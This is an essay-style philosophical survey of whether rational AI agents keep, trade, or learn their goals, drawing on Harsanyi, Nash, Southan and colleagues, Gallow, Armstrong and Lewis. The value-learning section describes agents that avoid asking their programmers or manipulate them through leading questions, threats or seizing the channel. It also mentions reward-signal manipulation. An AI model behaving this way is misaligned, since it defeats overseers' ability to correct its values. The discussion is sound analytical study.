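Agents with different goals can often serve each other without changing their values. If the paperclip agent owns a machine that makes only stamps, and the stamp agent owns one that makes only paperclips, they can swap. Each helps the other only because the swap serves its own goal. If they swap at the same moment, they don't need to trust each other.

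Trust matters when a deal has to last and nobody can enforce it. One solution is for both agents to adopt the same utility function. Suppose they are competing for 100 units of some resource, and each values every unit equally. If they fight, each has an even chance of getting all of it, and each loses 20 in the fighting:

Fight: 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 each

Pursue a joint function that divides the resource equally: 50 each

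Both old utility functions favour the merger. Once it is complete, neither agent has a reason to cheat, because they want the same thing.

The joint function could be the size of the smaller share, which is largest when each agent gets 50. But maximizing this function would sometimes mean refusing gambles that both agents would have liked. Suppose they could toss a fair coin for 104 units, with the winner taking everything. Each would expect 52, which is better than a certain 50, but the smaller share would be zero whoever won.

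The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group's joint utility function respects every preference the members share, including preferences about gambles, it must be a weighted sum of their own utility functions. With equal weights, the coin toss is worth 104 and dividing the resource is worth 100, so the merged agents choose the coin toss.

A weighted sum creates a different difficulty when each unit adds as much utility as the last. With equal weights, every division of 100 units gives the same total, so the sum does not favour an even split over giving everything to one agent, and the two agents would have to agree on the split separately. If one weight were even slightly larger, the sum would be highest when that agent got everything. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance in which both give half weight to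 each product. But if the same steel made 11 thumbtacks or 10 paperclips, the alliance would make only thumbtacks, and the paperclip maximiser would have done better to fight. The problem is less severe when each extra unit adds less utility than the last. If each agent's utility were the square root of its share, equal weights would give each agent 50 units, and weights of two to one would give them 80 and 20.

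Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and they can't be derived from the agents' utility functions alone, because the scale of each function is arbitrary. Multiplying one agent's utilities by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves the joint ranking unchanged. What each agent could get without a deal narrows the range, since neither will accept less than the 30 it expects from fighting. That allows any split from 30–70 to 70–30. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the split that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over fighting, which here is 50–50. If one agent had a 70% chance of winning, it could expect 50 from a fight and its rival 10, and Nash's rule would give them 70 and 30. The stronger agent gets more because it would do better in a fight, whether or not its goal is more worthwhile.

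An agent can also try to get a better deal by changing its values before a negotiation. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. If one has made itself hate any deal that gives it less than $80, and the other can see this, the other will probably settle for $20. But Miller and colleagues point out that if both have made this change, they both get nothing.

*Conceptual problems with utility functions*, an essay from an online discussion of AI alignment, concludes from such cases that utility functions leave out part of what agents value. People often appeal to fairness to settle on a division, and the essay treats fairness as part of how they decide, not as another feature of outcomes. A commenter replied that the utility function could simply include fairness. That may work for two people who already care about fairness in the same way, but the paperclip and stamp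 agents do not care about it at all, so they would have to bargain over the weights or find another rule.

### Where a series of changes can lead

A change that an agent's present values favour may lead to later changes that its original values would have opposed. In Miller and colleagues' continuation of the alliance story, the two allies meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and that threatens war unless they adopt the same attitude. Suppose war would leave them with 200 paperclips and 200 thumbtacks, and giving in would leave no paperclips and 600 thumbtacks. With half weight on each, they value war at 200 and giving in at 300, so they give in. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips, although it made each change because its utility function at the time favoured it.

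The agent could have protected itself when it joined the alliance by adding a condition that made it strongly dislike any later change that was worse by its original utility function. But partners want to know that an agent's new values will last, and may be suspicious of special conditions on how it can change them.

Competition could push agents further in the same direction. Miller and colleagues imagine many AGIs with the same technology competing for resources, where any that falls slightly behind dies. Each can win more resources by giving more weight in its utility function to whatever makes it a better ally or a more frightening enemy. If they can't agree on a limit, the survivors will give almost all the weight to influencing others. A paperclip maximiser might accept this because an agent that cares a little about paperclips will make more of them than a dead one. The result depends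 heavily on the competition leaving no slack, and nobody knows whether real AI systems will ever face such conditions.

These cases limit the preservation claim, because a rational agent will sometimes choose new terminal values. They still fit the reasoning behind the claim, since the agent judges every change by the utility function it has at the time. If the stamp collector withdrew his offer, the paperclip agent would have no reason to switch.

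For the same reason, none of the cases is a counterexample to the persuasion claim. The paperclip agent may end up valuing stamps for their own sake, but it changed its values to get the collector's 150 paperclips. He didn't have to convince it that stamps were worth wanting, and he could have got it to value string or bottle tops with the same offer.

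## Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

In the cases so far, rational agents changed their values only when doing so served the values they already had. But an agent might drop a goal and gain nothing by it. The usual argument for preserving goals implies that this would be a mistake. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, published in July 2025 by the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that it would not be instrumentally irrational.

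### The timing problem

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. She paints all day Monday and doesn't press the button. On Tuesday she no longer cares about the wall and leaves it half finished.

It is hard to identify a time when Marian was irrational. On Monday she wanted a blue wall and was painting one. She did nothing to finish it on Tuesday because she no longer wanted it finished, and nobody is irrational for neglecting a goal they do not have. Southan and colleagues conclude that abandoning a goal does not in itself mean failing to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

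They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). If Marian had excellent reasons to want the wall blue, she might be ends-irrational to abandon that goal. But Omohundro and Bostrom can't rely on this, because their prediction is supposed to cover agents with almost any goal, including agents that never assess their goals. Ends-rationality could also lead an agent to give up a goal if it looked for a good reason to have the goal and found none.

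Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so pressing the button would have been rational. They claim only that not pressing it was rational too. They do not predict that AI systems will drop their goals, and they allow that a system might keep a goal for other reasons, such as being unable to change its code. If they are right, the preservation claim is too strong, because a rational agent would often keep its terminal values but instrumental rationality would not require it to.

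### Is dropping the goal itself a mistake?

Critics reply that Marian went wrong on Monday, when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted the wall to be blue, and she knew it would be blue only if she pressed. If a blue wall has a utility of 1 and a half-finished wall has a utility of 0, then pressing scored 1 and not pressing 0 by the only values she had at the time.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure today that you will lack the means you need tomorrow. Marian would have been irrational, for example, if she had poured away her paint on Monday night while keeping her goal. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time it fails to achieve it.

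This answer seems to excuse too much. Suppose a woman expects to die tonight and wants her son to inherit her house, which he will do only if she signs a will today. If she doesn't sign, the failure happens after her death, when she has no goals. Yet she has clearly failed to take the means to what she wants. Southan and colleagues could limit their exception to cases where an agent drops a goal, but they would then need to explain why dropping a goal differs from not signing a will, when either can prevent the outcome the agent wanted.

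The objection also fits a standard account of instrumental rationality. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out a requirement proposed by the philosopher John Broome. Roughly, if you intend an end, believe it won't come about without a certain means, and believe the means won't come about unless you intend it now, rationality requires you to intend the means. The requirement concerns attitudes you hold at the same time. On Monday evening Marian intends the wall to be blue, believes it won't be unless she presses the button, and believes she won't press it unless she intends to. If she doesn't intend to press it, she violates the requirement on Monday, whatever she will want on Tuesday.

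She could still satisfy Broome's requirement by giving up the end. The requirement prohibits intending an end without intending the means, so a person can comply either by intending the means or by dropping the end. If Marian lost interest in the wall while deciding about the button, there might be no moment at which she violated it. The timing problem is therefore more convincing for goals that people give up while reconsidering them, as they often do with plans, than for a pill or a button whose effects come later. In those cases, the agent still has the old goal after making its choice.

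The answer also depends on what creates a requirement to take the means. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum thinks the requirement comes from acting intentionally in pursuit of an end, not from merely intending it. Brunero, in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, objects that someone can be instrumentally irrational about an intention before starting to act on it. Marian has already started painting, so the two views differ less about her than about someone who drops a plan for next year.

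### Caring about now and caring about later

Some of the dispute is about how far ahead an agent's goal extends. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a day and has 10 days left. After today's work, it can keep its goal or drop it and make no more paperclips. There are at least three ways to score these options.

| | Keep the goal | Drop the goal tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made today | 10 | 10 |
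| Paperclips made over all ten days | 100 | 10 |
| Days on which it fails at a goal it has that day | 0 | 0 |

An agent that cares only about today's paperclips is indifferent between keeping its goal and abandoning it. Critics say that the timing problem applies only to such short-sighted agents, since an agent that looked even one day further ahead would expect 20 paperclips from keeping the goal and 10 from abandoning it. They also doubt that an agent this short-sighted could rewrite itself.

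Southan and colleagues answer that short-sightedness is irrelevant, because their argument is about what having a goal requires of any agent. They would count failures as in the last row. By that count, Marian does not fail on Tuesday, because the wall is no longer her goal.

The last row would be a strange guide to action, though. Suppose the paperclip machine has a 10% chance of breaking down each day, so an agent that keeps its goal expects to fail on about one day in ten. An agent that wanted as few failures as possible would drop this goal and any other it might fail to achieve. It would resemble the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, which gave itself a goal it could not fail to satisfy. Southan and colleagues do not recommend dropping goals for this reason. They use the number of failures to decide whether an agent has been irrational, without assuming that agents try to minimize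 it.

A realistic agent that wants as many paperclips as possible uses the second row and keeps its goal. So the timing problem doesn't refute the theorem about realistic agents, which assumes they judge the future by their present utility function. But it shows that this assumption needs a defence, because an agent can have a goal without judging the future this way.

Parfit distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. Someone who wants to go swimming this evening usually wants to swim only if they still feel like it then, and they lose nothing by their own standards if the desire fades. A parent who wants a child to be safe next year wants this whether or not they will still care next year. If Marian's desire is like the swimmer's, it doesn't require her to press the button. If it is like the parent's, Southan and colleagues have not explained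 why she may ignore it on Monday.

Critics have similarly asked whether a goal that an agent would happily lose is really a goal. Southan and colleagues define a goal as any end that an agent intends to bring about, which covers both kinds of case. They don't want to assume that a superintelligent AI would care about its goals as humans do. This caution is reasonable, but it also means that the timing problem gives no reason to expect any particular AI to have goals like the swimmer's.

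An agent could also have reasons other than coherence to keep a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what someone ought to do from what it would be coherent for them to do, and suggests that the two will sometimes differ. Gandhi might refuse the murder pill because he believes that killing is wrong, and a person who gives up a lifelong ambition might be worse off without it. Southan and colleagues accept that such reasons can exist, but deny that they would apply to every intelligent agent, since an AI might have no moral beliefs and no well-being to lose.

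### What happens when desires are random?

Even if instrumental rationality permits an agent to abandon its goals, we can ask how often an agent would prefer to. Gallow studies this with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents them by a number for each possible world, which is higher the better that world satisfies her, and makes three assumptions about our uncertainty:

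- we expect every world to satisfy her equally well;
- each world is as likely to exceed this expectation by some amount as to fall short of it by the same amount;
- learning how well one world satisfies her tells us nothing about any other.

Gallow proves that in a single decision, with no later choices to consider, Sia is then just as likely to prefer any act A to another act B as to prefer B to A. So if her only decision were whether to keep or change her desires, we should give even odds to each.

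Sia is biased towards keeping her desires when she will have another choice afterwards. In Gallow's example, she first decides whether to change her desires and then chooses between two prizes, a and b. If she changes them, she will certainly choose a. If she keeps them, she will choose whichever prize she now prefers. So she compares the world where she changes and gets a with the better of two worlds where she keeps her desires, one where she gets a and one where she gets b. If the values she assigns to these worlds are random, the higher of two tends to be greater than a single one.

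Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If we draw the values of the three possible worlds from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. She keeps her desires in two of them, so the chance is exactly 2/3. With nine prizes it would be 9/10, because she would keep them in nine of the ten worlds.

These figures allow for the possibility that Sia cares about the change itself as well as the prizes. If she cares only about which prize she gets, there is a 50% chance that she prefers b and wants to keep her desires, and a 50% chance that she prefers a and doesn't mind whether they change. Either way, she has no reason to change them.

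The bias also depends on how much control she has over her future self. Suppose she could change her desires but bind herself in advance to take b, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Whether she kept or changed her desires, she would then get the better of two worlds, and the chance that she keeps them would fall to 50%. This fits the usual argument for preserving desires, that changed desires are bad because of what they lead the agent to do.

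Not every decision favours keeping one's desires. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia wants only to push the left-hand button as many times as possible. Pushing it makes her want to push only the right-hand button, and pushing that one makes her want to push the left again. The best way to achieve her goal is to keep changing it. Gallow thinks the bias should carry over from his prize example to many other decisions, but he doesn't prove this. He knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face.

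The 2/3 measures our ignorance about which desires Sia has, not a tendency inside her. She has particular desires, and in a given decision they either favour a change or don't. Thorstad's objection to the theorem about power therefore applies here too. Gallow notes that an AI trained for some task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want something picked at random, but he sets this aside for the sake of argument.

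Sia also judges the future by her present desires throughout, a point Southan and colleagues dispute. Gallow's results therefore support the preservation claim only for agents that already care about the future in the usual way.

### Paying to change back

Perhaps it is irrational to have different values at different times, even if each set is consistent. Suppose Nora owns print A. On Monday she prefers print B and pays $1 to swap. On Tuesday, as she foresaw, she prefers A again, and she pays $1 to swap back. She now has the print she started with and is $2 poorer.

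Nora's loss looks like the result of the trick a bookmaker could play on someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but her preferences never conflict at a single moment, as that person's do. Any mistake she made was probably on Monday. She knew that she would swap back, so she was choosing between ending Tuesday with A and ending it with A and $2 less. If she cared only about which print she would end up with, buying B was a waste by her Monday tastes as well as her Tuesday ones. If one evening with B on the wall was worth more than $2 to her, she made no mistake. If she had not foreseen the change, she would just have been unlucky. In none of these cases does the loss show that it was irrational for her tastes to change.

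In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Robert Strotz considered people who make a plan and then abandon it, although nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose someone values anything they can't have today at half its full worth. On Monday they are offered $10 on Wednesday or $15 on Thursday, which they value at $5 and $7.50, so they plan to wait for the $15. On Wednesday they value the $10 in full and the $15 still at $7.50, so they take the $10. Strotz showed that people avoid this conflict if they discount the future at a constant rate. Others, if they foresee the conflict, can either commit themselves in advance or choose the best plan they will actually follow.

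Peter Hammond's *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976) uses the example of a potential addict. This person would most like to try a drug and then stop, would next prefer never to try it, and would least like to become addicted. They also know that once they have tried it, they will prefer to carry on. A naive chooser tries the drug, planning to stop, and becomes addicted. A sophisticated chooser realises that they would not stop, so they never try it and get their second choice. If Nora made a mistake when she bought print B, it was the naive chooser's mistake of foreseeing a change of taste but not planning around it.

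Foresight does not always help. Suppose Nora also has a garden, and that on Monday she cares only about her orchids and on Tuesday only about her roses. On Monday she can save one orchid by digging up three roses, and on Tuesday she can save one rose by digging up three orchids. She knows on Monday that she will dig up the orchids on Tuesday whatever she does now, so by her Monday values she should dig up the roses and save one orchid. On Tuesday she can't undo Monday's digging, so by her Tuesday values she should dig up the orchids and save one rose. She ends up with two fewer orchids and two fewer roses than if she had left the garden alone, which is worse by both sets of values.

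This is a prisoner's dilemma between Nora on Monday and Nora on Tuesday. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* explains that rational choice theory models a person over time as a series of selves, or "timeslices". Their preferences may differ, so they can face the same problems of cooperation as separate people.

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks such a case need not involve any irrationality. He holds time-slice rationality, the view that every requirement of rationality applies at a single moment. Thoma (2024) notes that many decision theorists hold this view and cites a 2015 book in which Hedden defends it at length. If two gardeners with different tastes had done the same damage, we would regret the result without concluding that either was irrational. On Hedden's view, Nora on Monday and Nora on Tuesday are much like those two gardeners.

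Tenenbaum disagrees, and thinks someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it, a view Andreou (2023) discusses. This might be true of a writer who puts off a book every morning. Taking any one day off makes almost no difference to whether the book gets written, but after ten years of days off there is no book. It seems natural to say that the writer was irrational over the decade, even if no single day off was a mistake. According to Thoma, Andreou also thinks that instrumental rationality constrains agents over time.

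But the decade looks like a failure because the writer wants to finish the book throughout it, whereas Nora has no goal that lasts from Monday to Tuesday. One can accept Tenenbaum's view of the writer and still deny that Nora was irrational, unless rationality also requires people to keep the same goals or to compromise with their future selves. The loss in the garden does give her a reason on Monday to prevent the change of taste, or to make a binding agreement with her Tuesday self, if either is possible. This is a practical reason to keep her values stable, and its strength depends on how much damage the two selves would otherwise do.

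Sophisticated choosers, such as Hammond's, take a foreseen change of taste as given and plan around it. Gallow contrasts them with resolute choosers, who pick the best plan at the start and keep to it even when they would later do better by departing from it. Wolfgang Spohn's *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (2009) argues that models of both kinds include what a person will prefer at each stage but omit an important consideration, whether the change leaves the person better or worse placed to judge.

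For example, someone at a party may know that after four drinks they will want to drive home, and so give their car keys to a friend. Someone starting a course on opera may know that by the end they will want to spend their evenings at performances that now bore them. A model could represent both people as having the same options, present preferences and pattern of change. Yet the drinker has good reason to obstruct their later self, while the student may have good reason to trust theirs. If Spohn is right, an agent that foresees an argument changing its terminal values cannot decide whether to avoid the argument from that fact alone. It also needs to know whether the cause of the change would be more like the drinks or the course.

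## Can an agent be uncertain about its values and learn what they are?

An agent can be uncertain about its values if it has several candidate utility functions and gives each some probability of being correct. It can then treat an argument as evidence about which candidate is correct, and act differently. Whether that counts as persuasion depends on what makes a candidate correct.

Finding out what one values is different from coming to value something new. A man who retires early may discover that he never cared much about his salary and had been going to work to be with his colleagues. This was already true while he was working. A woman who has no interest in football may start going to matches with her daughter and end up caring whether the team wins. She could not have discovered that concern a year earlier, because she did not yet have it.

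### Choosing without knowing what one values

Suppose Maya has money to give to a wildlife charity. She is unsure whether she ultimately cares about the survival of species or the welfare of individual animals. She can pay for a breeding programme or an animal hospital, and the two candidate utility functions score them as follows.

| | If she cares about species | If she cares about individual animals |
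|---|---|---|
| Breeding programme | 10 | 2 |
| Animal hospital | 1 | 8 |

She can score an outcome o by averaging the candidates' verdicts, weighting each candidate v by its probability given her evidence e:

Score(o) = Σ P(v | e) × v(o)

At first she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she cares about species, so she prefers the breeding programme:

Breeding programme: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

Animal hospital: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.8

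Her friend Tom, who cares only about individual animals, then asks her to imagine that a species of beetle dies out painlessly and that equally contented beetles of another species take its place. Maya finds that she doesn't mind. She thinks she would have had a 15% chance of reacting this way if she cared about species, and a 90% chance if she cared about individuals. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she cares about species falls to

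(0.6 × 0.15) / (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.09/0.45 = 0.2.

Her choice now reverses:

Breeding programme: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

Animal hospital: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.6

Maya also had a good reason to listen to Tom. Before he spoke, her best option scored 6.8. If she had known what he was going to ask, she would have expected a 45% chance that she wouldn't mind and would choose the hospital, which would score 6.6. In the other 55% of cases she would mind, which would make her about 93% confident that she cared about species and raise the breeding programme's score to about 9.4. The weighted average is 8.15, so hearing the argument raised her expected score by 1.35. An agent certain that it wants only paperclips would gain nothing from discussing what to value.

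A person's values can also be evidence about their other values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes that people hold many of their values as means to more basic ones, and that observers could use these connections to predict what someone would want in unfamiliar situations. For example, if Maya already objects to killing healthy goats to protect a rare plant, a concern for individual animals would explain her objection better than a concern for species.

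### Has Tom persuaded her?

If the correct candidate is the one that describes what Maya already cares about, Tom has only helped her discover that she shares his goal. This falls under the exception that LessWrong's wiki makes for people who are mistaken about what they want.

The case is closer to persuasion if the correct candidate is the one that is *worth* caring about. Tom has then given her a reason to think his goal is worth pursuing for its own sake, and she now pursues it for that reason. As in the "fuzzle" case, a defender of the persuasion claim could reply that her one terminal value, to pursue whatever is worth caring about, has not changed.

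A formula for AI systems that learn their values makes this reply precise. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, scores each possible world w by how likely each candidate is to be correct in that world:

U(w) = Σ P(v is correct | w) × v(w)

Evidence changes the agent's beliefs about which world it is in, but U stays the same. The proof that no message can change a fixed utility function therefore applies to this agent too, but a good enough argument can still lead the agent to pursue any of the candidate goals. It seems strained to say that Maya now helps animals only as a means, because she is not trying to bring about some further thing, called worth, that the animals' welfare would cause.

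In Armstrong's model, the facts that determine which candidate is correct are the ones the programmers have told the agent to treat as relevant. He does not assume that there are moral truths.

Nothing Tom says can change the list of candidates in Maya's model, their scales or her rule for updating. If the beauty of landscapes is not on her list, its probability is zero and no evidence can raise it. If Tom got her to care about landscapes for their own sake, he would have changed her values and not just her beliefs about them.

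The scales matter because the candidates use different units. Multiplying every score in the species column by 3 would not change that candidate's ranking of the options. But after Tom's argument, the breeding programme would score 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6 and the hospital 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 7, so Maya would still prefer the breeding programme. Her reaction to the beetles is evidence about which candidate is correct, but she can't use it to compare a point on one scale with a point on the other.

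Maya's rule for updating determines what counts as evidence for her. She treats her own reactions as informative, while someone else might attribute the same reaction to a dislike of beetles. The model leaves out cases where an argument convinces her to change the rule itself. It therefore shows that some apparent conversions could be discoveries, but not that all of them are.

### Agents that avoid learning their values

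In 2011, the AI researcher Daniel Dewey proposed building agents that are uncertain about their values, and called them value learners. Their designers would not have to write down a complete and correct goal before switching them on. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warns that a superintelligent machine would do what its designers had programmed it to do, which might not be what they intended.

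Dewey's agent considers every possible future and judges each by the utility functions that the evidence in that future would support. *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. The drone doesn't know which the owner would prefer, but it can phone to ask. In a future where the owner says "home" and the drone delivers there, the drone has evidence that the owner prefers home, so it should count that delivery as a success.

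Armstrong shows what can go wrong if an agent judges its future acts by its present values. He imagines an agent that is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which value is right. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.5 × 1.

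| | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by its present values | 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Judged by what it would have learned | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

The agent judges by its present values and refuses to ask, because an answer in favour of cakes would stop it from causing deaths, which it now half values. A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, might stop itself from learning new values for the same reason.

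Judging each future by what the agent would have learned solves this problem but leaves another. Suppose the agent has worked out that its programmers would tell it to value cakes, but its design keeps it evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths until it hears them say so. Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question although it knows the answer. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would go to considerable trouble to ask, although it would already know the answer.

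An agent that learns its values by asking people questions could ask leading questions, pick respondents likely to give the answer it wants, or wait until they are tired. In extreme cases, it might threaten them, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. Armstrong calls this kind of behaviour "motivated value selection".

Armstrong bases his remedy on a rule from probability theory, that a consistent reasoner cannot expect evidence to move a probability in a particular direction. For instance, someone who knows that tomorrow's forecast will convince them it is going to rain should be convinced already. He proposes a similar rule for values, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics": the agent's actions should not change the probability it expects to give each candidate set of values later. Under this rule, an agent that knew its programmers would say "cakes"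 would already value cakes, and would have no reason to avoid asking.

This rule is still too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects to make three of the easier thing, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But if its programmers would say that the harder thing is the right one, asking would lead it to make only one, worth 1. The agent therefore avoids asking, even though asking would leave the expected probability of each candidate at 0.5. To prevent this, the rule has to hold given any fact the agent might learn, such as the fact that cakes are easier. Armstrong admits it is unclear how to build an agent that satisfies the stronger rule, or whether the rule is too strict to be useful.

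He also describes a simpler design that makes the agent indifferent to changes in its values. Suppose an agent expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 40 stamps if a signal switches its goal to stamps. At the switch, its designers set its utility to the number of stamps, minus the 40 it expects to make, plus the 100 it would have expected from paperclips. It expects a utility of 100 either way, so it neither blocks the signal nor tries to cause it. After the switch it makes as many stamps as it can, because adding a constant to its utility doesn't affect its choices.

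An agent made indifferent in this way doesn't care at all about the goals it will have later. Before a switch from valuing paperclips to valuing stamps, it would destroy a machine that could print a thousand stamps if that gained it one extra paperclip. It might also neglect the mechanism that updates its values, or build other agents that lack one. The design shows that a rational agent need not resist changes to its goals, although the agent isn't persuaded to adopt the new ones.

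### Does believing that something is good require wanting it?

In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis argued that decision theory contradicts desire as belief, the idea that a rational agent always wants things exactly as much as she believes them to be good. If the idea were true, convincing her that a goal was good would be enough to make her want it. Lewis presented desire as belief as one way to deny the view, which he took from Hume, that no belief by itself requires a desire.

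Desire as belief measures value on a scale from 0 to 1 and sets the value of a proposition A equal to the probability that A is good:

V(A) = P(A is good)

Let A be the proposition that the breeding programme goes ahead. Suppose Maya gives A a probability of 0.5, gives "A is good" a probability of 0.5, and thinks the two are independent. She therefore values A at 0.5. A friend who knows the truth then says, "If they've cancelled it, that's a pity." If Maya takes this strictly, she learns only that at least one of the two propositions is true.

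| | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| It goes ahead, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It goes ahead, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It doesn't go ahead, but this would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It doesn't go ahead, and this would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that A is good has risen to 2/3, so by desire as belief Maya should now value A at 2/3. But in Jeffrey's theory, the value of A depends only on the ways A could be true. After the remark, the two cases in which the programme goes ahead are still equally likely, so the value of A should stay at 0.5, which contradicts the value of 2/3.

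The gap can be wider in the other direction. If the friend had said, "If it goes ahead, it will be a mistake," Maya would have ruled out only the case in the top row. The probability of "A is good" would then have been 1/3, but the value of A should have been 0, because A would not have been good in any remaining case where it was true.

The argument relies on an assumption called Invariance, which is that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. Pacuit (2011), in *Rationality*, gives the general proof in a few lines. If desire as belief holds both before and after the agent learns A, then

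P(A is good) = V(A) = V(A) after learning A = P(A is good | A).

A and "A is good" must therefore remain independent whatever the agent learns. Remarks like the friend's make this impossible. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) adds that it doesn't help to make the value of A only roughly equal to the probability that A is good, or proportional to it, because the two can differ greatly.

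### Replies to Lewis

Some critics reject Invariance. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) separate factual propositions from evaluative ones and show that desire as belief and Invariance can both hold if the two kinds are independent and the agent learns only facts. The friend's remark mixes fact and evaluation. Bradley and List argue that once the remark has made A and its goodness depend on each other, we should no longer expect Invariance to hold, because the news that the programme is going ahead is now evidence about whether it is good. They conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only in cases where one of its premises is implausible.

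*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) goes further and argues that Invariance is inconsistent with Jeffrey's theory. On the usual interpretation, the desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, learning that you will is hardly news, however much you want to survive. As a proposition becomes certain, its desirability therefore moves towards that of having no news at all. Your ranking of possible worlds can stay the same while desirabilities change in this way, so the change does not mean that you care less about being alive. In *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Stefánsson also argues that Invariance conflicts with decision theory, although he notes that Jeffrey himself accepted a thesis that implies it.

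Rejecting Invariance doesn't save desire as belief, because *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives a simpler counterexample. Suppose two of your friends fall off a boat. You are 90% sure that it would be good to save one of them, and you think saving both would be about twice as desirable. Under desire as belief, the probability that it would be good to save both would have to be 1.8, which is impossible. If you were instead 95% sure that it would be good to save both, saving the second friend would add almost no value. Desire as belief fails here because it treats goodness as all or nothing, so it can represent greater value only as greater confidence.

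*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) suggests that desire as belief might survive in a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by their effects. The same case counts against this suggestion, because someone who looks only at effects will also think that rescuing two friends is about twice as good as rescuing one, and will be just as unable to express this as a probability.

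Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it treats "A is good" as the same proposition throughout. Suppose that when Maya calls something good, she means that she approves of it. What she means could then depend on her state of mind, just as what "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is. When the friend's remark changes her beliefs, it may also change which proposition "A is good" expresses, so that its probability still matches her desire. Lewis foresaw this reply but thought it too easy, because it wouldn't make "A is good" a claim about objective goodness. The reply also makes disagreement harder to explain. If Tom says that the hospital is good and Maya says that it isn't, each may be correctly reporting their own attitude. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they have similar minds can still treat such a difference as a sign that one of them has gone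 wrong.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Lewis's proof succeeds. In *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, Campbell (2017) says that most critics have accepted the proof and disputed only its importance, but argues that Lewis's own principles disprove one of its assumptions.

### Desire as expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes a replacement that is consistent with decision theory. A rational person wants something to the degree that they expect it to be good:

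V(A) = Σ g × P(the world is good to degree g | A)

After the friend's first remark, half of A's probability is on cases where A is good, so A's value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, as it should be. The thesis also fits the accident at sea, because saving two friends can be good to a higher degree than saving one.

Maya takes an expectation of this kind when she chooses between the breeding programme and the hospital, so Lewis's result does not count against her method. When an outcome would itself be evidence about which candidate is correct, she should correct her simple formula by using the candidates' probabilities given that outcome, as Armstrong's formula does for each world separately.

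Broome thinks that both sides of the argument about Hume can accept his thesis while still disagreeing about what makes a world good. If goodness ultimately depends on an agent's own desires, the paperclip agent satisfies the thesis by wanting each world in proportion to its paperclips. If goodness doesn't depend on those desires, a rational agent who learned that stamps were good would have to want them. So Lewis has refuted one simple account of how an argument about goodness could produce a desire, but defending the persuasion claim requires a reason to reject all such accounts.

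### When the agent's picture of the world is wrong

So far, every candidate utility function has assigned a number to every outcome. That may stop being true when an agent learns that the world is not made of what it thought. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in its model.

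The programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because the agent will receive inputs whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build such agents to change the world. A reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes, and the agent might learn to manipulate the signal.

His alternative is to translate the utility function from the old model to the new one. For each state in the new model, a map gives the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to, and the new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A second map translates in the opposite direction. A computer program searches for the pair of maps that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of the agent's actions and what the agent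 will observe.

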